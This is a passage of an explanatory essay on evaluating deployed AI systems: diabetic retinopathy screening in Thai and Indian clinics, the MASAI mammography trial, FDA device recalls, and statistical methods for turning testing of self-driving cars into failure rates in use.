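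The network flagged 97 per cent of the images showing moderate or worse disease (its sensitivity), while the graders flagged about 73 per cent. It passed 96 per cent of the healthy images (its specificity), slightly below the graders' 98 per cent.

These sensitivities are probably too high, because the panel mainly reviewed images on which the network and the grader disagreed. If both had missed the disease, the image usually counted as healthy. The researchers had the panel check a random 5 per cent of the images on which they agreed, and used the results to estimate what a full review would have shown. This lowered the network's sensitivity to 86 per cent and the graders' to 61 per cent. The gap stayed at about 25 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives only the higher figures.

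The team also left out 4,595 of 29,943 images, or 15 per cent, because the grader, the network or both had classified them as ungradable, meaning too poor to assess. In a sample of images on which the grader and the network differed about quality, specialists agreed with the network's rating 71 per cent of the time. A clinic still has to decide what to do with patients whose images are ungradable. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out these images, and images that showed other eye diseases, may have inflated the results.

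### Photographs from a busy clinic

Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used a deep learning system at 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). They visited the clinics over eight months in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai (Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020).

Before the system arrived, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. Beede and colleagues found that results typically took another one to two weeks. The network could in principle answer within ten minutes, but it rejected images below a set quality, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that the network rejected more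 than a fifth of the images.

Under the original study rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see an ophthalmologist, usually at another clinic on another day. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed no disease, and wasted time retaking or editing them.

An invented example shows how many unnecessary referrals such a rule can cause. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease, and the network rejects the photographs of 200, at the same rate for healthy and diseased patients. On the other 800 it has a sensitivity of 97 per cent and a specificity of 96 per cent, so it flags about 78 patients correctly and 29 wrongly. The clinic refers these 107 patients and the 200 whose photographs were rejected. Of the 900 healthy patients, 209 make an unnecessary trip. Only 77 per cent of healthy patients avoid a referral, even though the network's specificity on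 the images it grades is 96 per cent.

The network also ran on distant computers, so clinics had to upload each photograph over the internet. At one clinic, patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and a nurse said that staff could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

Nurses also saw advantages. Several complained that doctors dismissed their readings of the photographs, and they hoped the network's results would support them. Beede reports that the system could help nurses identify a positive case at once and refer the patient sooner. She told MIT Technology Review that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool.

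All of these problems can occur even when the network doesn't make a wrong diagnosis. The network may be right to refuse to grade a dark photograph, but the service still fails a healthy patient who loses a day's work as a result. The mail sorter was the opposite case, because the letter arrived despite the network's error.

A test generator could have blurred and darkened stored photographs until the network rejected them, but it could not have predicted how many dark photographs the nurses would take or what would happen to the patients afterwards. A validity check might even have removed such images from the test, as it would remove the almost white frame from a car's camera.

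The system at first automatically referred every patient with ungradable images. During the study, the research team changed this rule so that specialists reviewed those images together with the patient's medical records. This reduced unnecessary travel without changing the network, but it took up the time of specialists, who were in short supply in Thailand.

### Accuracy in the same programme

Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a study of the system's accuracy in use. That study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its result during the visit, and a regional retina specialist also read every image as a safety precaution. The researchers excluded patients with earlier retinal treatment or a diagnosis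 of serious retinopathy because the programme exists to find new cases.

The main target was vision-threatening disease, meaning severe retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema). The 2019 study also gave results for this narrower target, so a rough comparison is possible.

| | Stored photographs | Patients in clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Network's sensitivity | 93.6% | 91.4% |
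| Network's specificity | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| Human readers' sensitivity | 63.5% | 84.8% |
| Human readers' specificity | 99.7% | 95.5% |

In the first column, the human readers were the ordinary regional graders and the figures count images. In the second, the readers were retina specialists and the figures count patients. Even so, the network clearly still worked in the clinic, where it found significantly more of the diseased patients than the specialists did and raised about as many false alarms. Its false alarms rose from about 2 in every 100 healthy cases on stored photographs to about 5 in the clinic, which is enough to matter in a large programme.

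Most of the problems in the two studies came from the setting. When the network gave a diagnosis, it was usually right, but dim rooms, slow connections and the rule for rejected images caused delays and wasted journeys. The developers are partly responsible for the quality threshold, however, because they had trained the network on high-quality images and could have prepared it better for poor ones.

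The study reports that 4.5 per cent of the patients whom the network classified as free of vision-threatening disease had it, but its other figures imply a rate of about 2 per cent. The calculations may cover different groups of patients.

The system referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5 per cent, for diabetic eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. It is not clear how many of them benefited. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary on the study, calls several of the expected benefits "implied but unproven", including that patients might be more likely to attend a referral they receive on the spot. It also points out that more referrals will not save anyone's sight if the local health system has no specialist to treat the patients, and that nobody had yet validated solutions to the internet and camera problems.

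A registered Thai study could provide some of the missing evidence by comparing patients screened by AI with patients screened by health-care staff. The planned enrollment is 34,500 patients across the two groups, according to the registry copy published by Veeva.

### Different patients and different products

The same network can be much more useful in one region than in another because the patients differ. A nurse who gets a positive result wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. This is the positive predictive value,

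$$PPV = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $p$ the share of cases with the disease. In the photographs that Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used, macular oedema requiring referral appeared in 17.4 per cent of images from one region and 2.3 per cent from another. Across the country, the network detected it with a sensitivity of 95.3 per cent and a specificity of 98.2. If these two values held in both regions, a positive result would be right 92 per cent of the time in the first region and only 55 per cent of the time in the second.

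The nurses in the second region might reasonably come to distrust the system, even though the network had not changed. A benchmark with similar numbers of healthy and diseased images would not reveal this problem. The formula is easy to apply if the share of diseased patients is known, but sensitivity can also vary between regions. For macular oedema, it ranged from 86 to 100 per cent.

Good results for Google's network are weak evidence that its competitors work well. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several systems for use in India's public clinics. Their sensitivity ranged from 60 to 98 per cent and their specificity from 14 to 96 per cent. A system with a specificity of 14 per cent refers 86 per cent of healthy patients. The system with the best overall record found only 68 per cent of cases. The US Food and Drug Administration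 had set a benchmark of 85 per cent for sensitivity in the trial of another eye-screening product.

The researchers then tested the best system on images taken by a skilled optometrist, and results may be worse when less experienced staff take them. In many poorer countries, field workers photograph patients in medical camps with handheld cameras and without drops to widen the pupil. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites earlier research in which this type of camera reduced the proportion of gradable images by about 20 per cent.

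### A randomised trial of breast screening

Better evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In the trial's AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. The radiologists still made the decision, so the trial tested the program and staff together.

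The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the AI group or to ordinary screening, so both groups should have had the same mix of patients. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found a 44 per cent drop in radiologists' reading work with AI, and another found that screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers.

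Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. A benchmark of labelled mammograms can include such cases only after someone has followed the women for that long.

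HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a set margin, and it succeeded. ecancer describes the difference as a 12 per cent reduction. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers. If the two methods were equally good, chance would still produce a difference of 11 or more about four times in ten, so the reduction is uncertain.

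According to epocrates, the trial also found significantly higher sensitivity in the AI group than with ordinary screening, where it was 73.8 per cent, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught. The published rates and the 29 per cent increase in detection imply a sensitivity of about 80 per cent for the AI group. Most of the gain comes from the additional cancers found at screening, since sensitivity would still have been about 78 per cent if the number of interval cancers had not fallen.

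By the same calculation, AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers, and about 11 fewer appeared between screening rounds. Many of the other 64 or so might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Women in the AI group had fewer aggressive and advanced cancers between rounds, which is encouraging, but longer follow-up is needed to find out whether fewer of them die.

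MASAI supports using this arrangement in Sweden and concludes that health services may consider adopting it. It doesn't support removing the second radiologist altogether, because two people still read the mammograms with high risk scores. A country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram would also be starting from a different standard.

Results on past mammograms can look more impressive. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that an experimental system identified 25 per cent of interval cancers that screening had missed. In practice, a radiologist would also have to accept the system's finding and call the woman back, and further tests would have to confirm the cancer. MASAI included those steps, which may partly explain its much smaller effect on interval cancers.

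### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Most medical AI products reach the market without a trial like MASAI. The FDA usually authorises them through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require testing on new patients, as TechTarget notes.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) checked 950 AI-enabled devices, authorised up to November 2024, against the FDA's recall database. It found that 60 of them (6.3 per cent) had been recalled, with 182 recall events in total. MedTech Dive reports that the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

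These figures do not give a failure rate for image-reading networks. The totals combine imaging products with other devices on the FDA's list that read no images, such as heart monitors. The categories of cause also include physical hazards, which may be unrelated to a learned component. One problem can lead to several recall numbers, each covering several devices, so the researchers counted recalls in more than one way. The total number of recalls is therefore a poor measure of distinct faults, like the total number of failures from a test generator.

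A recall does not prove that a device harmed anyone. Like Waymo's, it may be a software update that the company issues before anyone is hurt. A network that misses a disease may also harm a patient without causing a recall, because nobody connects the late diagnosis with the device.

Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. The researchers sorted the devices by whether the FDA's summary described no validation, validation on past data or validation on new patients, according to Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance*. Tinglong Dai, who led the study, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. This fits the idea that early testing catches faults but does not prove it, because companies that skip trials may also be less careful in other ways, and users have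 more chances to notice a fault in a widely sold device.

Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found a similar link among 903 devices. Their result is only partly independent, because both studies examined FDA-authorised devices and probably covered many of the same ones. They measured missing information about clinical studies, but a manufacturer may have run a study that the public record does not describe.

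They also estimated that devices with reports of incorrect use had 3.3 times the recall rate of others. The estimate ranges from 0.97 to 10.7, so there may be no real difference. If the link is real, it points to a kind of problem that tests of the network alone would miss, as they would have missed the crowded clinics in Thailand.

### Checking a system after its release

Even a good trial tests a system only with the patients, cameras and staff involved. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* advises developers to keep monitoring a system, because changes in the patients or their surroundings can affect its accuracy unexpectedly. Google's own eye-screening network has provided more than a million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia, according to Hassidim and Chou, and its Indian and Thai partners aim for 6 million over ten years.

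Specialists can monitor such a system by reviewing a random sample of its cases. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, did this for 4,537 of more than 600,000 patients whom Google's network had screened. For severe or worse retinopathy, the network's sensitivity was 97.0 per cent and its specificity 96.4 per cent. The network graded all the severe cases it missed as moderate, so the researchers put the rate of clinically important misses at zero.

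This is strong evidence that the network still worked well across the programme. Many of the researchers worked for Google, but the random sample is a strength because it includes patients the network had classified as healthy. Reviewing only the flagged patients would reveal false alarms but not missed disease.

Even with a sample of this size, evaluators could fail to notice that a system performs poorly at one clinic. If 5 per cent of patients had severe disease, the sample would contain about 227 such patients, enough to estimate the overall sensitivity to within about two percentage points. If they came from 100 clinics, each clinic would contribute only two or three. The system could miss half the severe cases at a clinic with a faulty camera with little effect on the overall sensitivity.

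Clinics can watch for some local problems without specialist review. If one clinic's share of rejected images jumps from 10 to 25 per cent in a week, someone should check the camera, the lighting and the training of new staff. Clinics can also track the share of patients referred, although this also changes when more patients have the disease. Neither measure would reliably show that the network had begun to miss disease in clear photographs, so clinics would still need the random reviews.

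In the Thai study, specialists read every image, which could catch missed disease soon after the visit. But the programme had adopted the network because Thailand had too few specialists, so it can't keep having them read every image. In breast screening, interval cancers are a better check on missed disease than a second opinion on the same image, but they can take up to two years to appear, and the hospital may have replaced the software by then.

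## From faults found to a failure rate in use

A random sample of screened patients can show how often a diagnostic system fails in use, because the sample contains each kind of patient in roughly the proportion found in clinics. The failures found by a test generator are not a sample of this kind, so their number alone does not give a failure rate.

Suppose a car meets situations of kind $i$, such as a stopped school bus, $r_i$ times per mile on average, and fails in a share $f_i$ of them. Over $M$ miles it meets about $r_i M$ of these situations and fails in $r_i f_i M$. Adding up all the kinds and dividing by $M$ gives the failure rate in use:

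$$\lambda = \sum_i r_i f_i$$

Zhao, Huang and colleagues gave a formula of the same form for image classifiers, with a probability per input instead of a rate per mile. A generator searches for situations in which $f_i$ is high and can find them without any information about $r_i$.

### A hundred faults and one

Suppose testers find and fix a hundred faults, each of which would have caused one failure per billion miles, but miss one fault that causes a failure every million miles. Before the repairs, the failure rate per mile was

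$$100 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-6} = 1.1 \times 10^{-6}$$

After the testers remove the faults they found, the failure rate is $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$. They have removed 99 per cent of the faults but only about 9 per cent of the failures. If they had instead found and removed only the one fault they missed, they would have removed 91 per cent of the failures.

Even careful testers could have missed this fault. Each of the hundred faults they found might involve an arrangement of vehicles that occurs once in a billion miles and always makes the car crash. A search that steers towards crashes is good at finding such arrangements. The missed fault might involve a situation that the car meets every 10,000 miles and handles correctly 99 times out of 100. If the testers tried that situation ten times, they would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Grouping similar failures, as Aghababaeyan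 and colleagues did, might reduce a long list of failures to these hundred faults, but it would not show how little they add to the failure rate in use.

Some evidence suggests that faults in real software are this unequal. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60 per cent of the faults in E. Adams's 1984 study of large IBM systems were "5,000-year bugs", which each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a small number of faults that caused frequent failures. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny, but one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. The data set also predates deep networks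 by decades, so it shows only that such inequality can occur.

A 5,000-year bug sounds negligible, but a fleet of 5,000 cars in constant use would encounter it about once a year.

### When looking for faults pays

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues judged test methods by how often the software would still fail after programmers fixed everything the tests revealed. They compared debug testing, in which testers choose inputs they expect to cause failures, with operational testing, in which testers draw inputs at random from the operational profile.

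They avoid the word "fault", because two programmers can repair the same failure in different ways and so disagree about what was wrong. They use "failure region" instead, meaning a set of failing inputs that one change to the program removes. Region $j$ has a failure rate $q_j$, the probability that the next input in use falls in it, and a detection rate $d_j$, the probability that a single test does. A region survives $T$ tests with probability $(1-d_j)^T$, so the average probability of failure after testing and repair is

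$$E[\theta] = \sum_j q_j (1-d_j)^T$$

In operational testing, $d_j$ equals $q_j$.

If the program has only one failure region, debug testing is better whenever $d$ is greater than $q$. As an invented example, suppose $q$ is 0.001 and the tester's choice of inputs raises $d$ to 0.01. After 500 tests, the region has a 61 per cent chance of going undetected under operational testing and a 0.7 per cent chance under debug testing. Debug testing would still be better if each of its tests cost five times as much, because each is ten times as likely to find the region.

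When there are several failure regions, debug testing is sure to be better if it has the higher detection rate for every one. Frankl and colleagues think testers often assume this, and call it a very strong assumption. If it doesn't hold, testers can face what the paper calls the "debugger's nightmare", finding and repairing one trivial failure after another while the failure region that matters goes undetected.

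Dividing the inputs into kinds and testing each kind equally can make failures easier or harder to find. Suppose a tester divides traffic into 20 kinds of situation, gives each 5 per cent of the tests, and samples within each kind as in ordinary use. If all the failures involve stopped school buses, which make up 0.1 per cent of situations, this plan tests them 50 times as often as operational testing would. If the failures occur in ordinary lane-keeping, which makes up 60 per cent of situations, the plan tests it only a twelfth as often. Zhao and colleagues apply the same argument to self-driving cars and conclude that neither testing chosen scenarios nor accumulating miles is always better.

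Frankl and colleagues also considered a program with one large failure region ($q$ = 0.01) and five small ones (0.001 each). Its failure probability is 0.015, and the goal is to reduce it to 0.01 or less with six tests. Debug testing uses one test for each region, with a 1 per cent chance of finding the large region and a much better chance of finding each small one.

| Method | Chance of finding any failure | Chance of reaching the goal | Average failure probability afterwards |
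|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 9% | 5.8% | 0.0144 |
| Debug testing, always finds each small region | 100% | 100% | 0.0099 |
| Debug testing, 70% chance for each small region | 99.8% | 17.6% | 0.0114 |
| Debug testing, 50% chance for each small region | 97% | 4.1% | 0.0124 |

(The paper prints 0.0010 for the average in the second row, apparently a result placed on the wrong line.) In the last row, debug testing is almost certain to find a failure but slightly less likely than operational testing to reach the goal. It is still better on average, so the choice depends on whether the tester wants the lowest average or the best chance of reaching the goal.

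The better method can also change as testing continues. In another of the paper's examples, debug testing is ahead after 400 tests, the two are equal after about 1,300, and operational testing is well ahead after 10,000. By then debug testing has removed the one large region but keeps missing the small ones. This is a reason to use both methods.

The model assumes that testers recognise every failure, that each repair removes exactly one region, and that no repair creates new failures. These assumptions are optimistic for ordinary programs and more so for deep networks. A generated image may have the wrong expected label. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that retraining a network on one group of errors can correct errors in other groups, and retraining can also create new errors. But the model's basic point does not depend on these assumptions. A repair improves reliability only as far as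 it prevents failures that would have happened in use.

### Miles without a failure

Operational testing also supports an estimate of the failure rate, even if the car never fails. If the probability of failure is $\theta$ per mile and each mile is independent of the others, the car completes $N$ miles without failing with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-\theta)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

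If the true rate were higher than $3/N$, a test this long would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. So a million miles without a failure rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, rates above three per million miles. The car with a hundred and one faults fails 1.1 times per million miles, so it has about a one in three chance of passing such a test with none of its faults repaired.

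This kind of test requires a great deal of driving when the harm is rare. To show that a car causes a given kind of fatal crash no more than once in 100 million miles, a company needs 300 million miles without one. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, and at that pace the test would take nearly three years. If one such crash occurred, the requirement would rise to about 474 million miles. A car with a true rate of one in 100 million would have only a 5 per cent chance of driving the first 300 million miles without such a crash, so only a much safer car is likely to pass.

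The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant. Zhao and colleagues point out that a software update or a change in the surroundings can break that assumption. Between August and November 2025, Waymo released the software it blames for the school bus failures, and then a fix. Miles driven with earlier software are some evidence about the later version, but a strict calculation cannot simply add the miles from both versions together.

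The same arithmetic applies in clinics. To show that a network misses fewer than 1 per cent of patients with a disease, evaluators must test it on about 300 patients who have the disease and find no misses. If 5 per cent of those screened have the disease, evaluators must establish the correct diagnosis for about 6,000 people.

Zhao and colleagues describe conservative Bayesian inference, a way to reduce the number of test miles needed. It combines the test results with partial prior knowledge, such as evidence about how carefully the company developed the system, and fills the gaps in that knowledge with the least favourable assumptions. The result is only as good as the earlier evidence, and the paper leaves open what evidence would be suitable for self-driving cars.

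### Rare failures that kill

A safety engineer could reply that a fatal failure is worth looking for however rarely it occurs. The hundred faults look unimportant only because the example counts every failure equally. Frankl and colleagues also count failures equally, but they acknowledge that the consequences vary greatly and suggest applying their results separately to each level of severity.

Another way to include severity is to multiply each term by the average harm $h_i$ that a failure causes:

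$$H = \sum_i r_i f_i h_i$$

Suppose a failure from the one remaining fault only scratches a bumper, and each failure from the other hundred faults does 1,000 times as much harm. The hundred then account for 99 per cent of the expected harm, so fixing them was the right priority.

The engineer's argument is even stronger for very reliable systems. Frankl and colleagues observe that if failures are extremely rare, operational testing will almost never trigger one, so a deliberate search is the only realistic way to improve the software further. The search might still find only failures too rare to matter, and even if it succeeds, it cannot show how reliable the software has become.

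Frequency still matters, even for severe failures. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would meet a situation that occurs once in a trillion miles about once in 10,000 years. An engineer who could prevent a fatal crash expected next year should do that first. Making this choice requires only a rough estimate of $r_i$, perhaps to within a factor of ten, but some test generators provide none. They often don't measure severity either, because a tool that tests a classifier on single images records wrong answers but not how the rest of the system would respond to them.

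### Correcting for how often a scenario occurs

Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario. A scenario is a short episode in traffic, such as another car cutting in at a certain speed and distance. The measure is the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from actual use, so common scenarios count more than rare ones.

Testers can estimate it without waiting for dangerous scenarios to turn up by chance. In importance sampling, they produce such scenarios more often than they occur on the road, then give each failure less weight to compensate. If the test produces scenario $x$ with probability $g(x)$ and it occurs in use with probability $Op(x)$, the estimate from $n$ tests is

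$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} I(x_k)\,\frac{Op(x_k)}{g(x_k)}$$

where $I$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. As an invented example, suppose dangerous cut-ins make up one scenario in 10,000 on the road and one in 10 in the test. Each failure in a cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a failure. If the car crashes in 20 of 100 cut-ins during 1,000 tests and nowhere else, the estimate is 0.02 failures in 1,000 tests, or one in 50,000.

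The method needs a reasonable estimate of both probabilities. A tool that follows gradients until the network makes a mistake has no obvious $g(x)$, so a later correction can't turn its count of failures into a failure rate. The tool's designers would have to build in the sampling from the start.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The researchers built a simulated copy of Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan, and filled it with traffic modelled on recordings of human drivers. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the rate of 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. The researchers then made the surrounding vehicles behave dangerously more often and corrected the crash estimate for this. From about 3,500 laps,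 they estimated that Autoware would crash about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

They also tested Autoware on a set of chosen scenarios, and it passed 6 of 14. The failures revealed weaknesses, such as braking too late for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but we can't calculate a crash rate from them because the researchers deliberately tested more high-risk cases than ordinary traffic contains. The simulated laps produced a rate and also revealed specific faults. For example, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout after another vehicle edged in front of it, and its developers then fixed the problem.

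The close match with Michigan's figure is evidence that the simulated traffic was realistic on average, but not that the simulator accurately reproduced Autoware's own behaviour. The team drove a physical car running Autoware at Mcity, but only to show that the method could work there. It did not compare the estimated crash rate with any record of Autoware on public roads.

For comparing simulated with real results, Zhao and colleagues propose a criterion they call risk estimation fidelity. A simulator satisfies it if

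$$\Pr\left(|\hat\theta^{s} - \hat\theta^{r}| < \epsilon\right) > 1-\alpha$$

where $\hat\theta^{s}$ and $\hat\theta^{r}$ are the failure probabilities estimated from simulated and real tests, $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable difference, and $1-\alpha$ is the required confidence. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the probability of close enough agreement is about 83 per cent. The simulator therefore fails to reach 95 per cent, and its makers have to run more tests or improve it.

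The tolerance has to be small compared with the failure rate. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, a simulator in which the car never failed could pass with the same 2-point tolerance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small sample of real data will usually contain no rare failures, and that their calculation does not work in that case. Two similar totals can also come from different failures, as they did for the small car in *Mind the Gap!*.

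### Tests made from crash records

Some researchers have tried to make tests more like real driving by starting from real crashes. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, began with 2,295 crashes reported to NHTSA. They removed crashes whose descriptions were redacted or whose movements their simulator could not easily reproduce, which left 235. They sorted these into 20 clusters and used a language model to turn one crash from each cluster into a simulated scenario. The model then adjusted most of the scenarios to bring the vehicles closer together.

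In the resulting tests, the simulated car often hit the cones in work zones, which is a plausible weakness. Choosing one scenario per cluster is a sensible way to look for varied failures, but it discards the frequencies in the records. Work zones appeared in 9 of the 235 crashes, or 4 per cent, and in 4 of the 20 tests, one of them by mistake. The share of tests the car fails therefore does not indicate its crash rate. The language model also invented some of the events. For one cluster, the original description contained nothing useful about the crash, so the model made up a car running a red light.

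Others use the records to generate many more tests. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Txt2Sce*, converted crash reports from California into 33 scenarios and altered these to make 4,373. They detected 1,788 unexpected behaviours by Autoware in the altered scenarios. There were about 130 tests for each original crash, and most of them describe events that nobody recorded. The 1,788 behaviours also include some that were merely jerky or unintelligent.

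Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, used 143 crashes in China to set realistic ranges for speed, distance and braking in a rear-end collision. Baidu's Apollo driving software controlled the rear car in a simulator. An adaptive search found 84 per cent of the dangerous combinations within those ranges. That figure is a good measure of the search, but it counts every combination equally, whether drivers encounter it daily or almost never.

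Crash records contain some information about frequency, because they list failures in roughly the proportions in which they occurred and were reported. But many crashes at intersections could mean that cars pass through intersections often or that they handle them badly. Separating $r_i$ from $f_i$ requires a count of the times cars met each situation without incident, which crash records omit.

In all three studies, the system tested in the simulator also differed from the systems or drivers in the recorded crashes. Parashar and Fan, for example, tested a standard driving policy that comes with their simulator. None of these studies compares the failures a tool generates for a system with the failures that system later has in the field.

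A company with a large fleet could make that comparison. Before a release, it would generate failures for that version of the software and predict how often each would occur. Until the next update, it would record the version's failures on the road and how many times the cars met each situation. The comparison would show how often each predicted failure occurred and which failures the tool had missed. Waymo's published crash rates would not be enough for this, because they combine every situation and many versions of the software.
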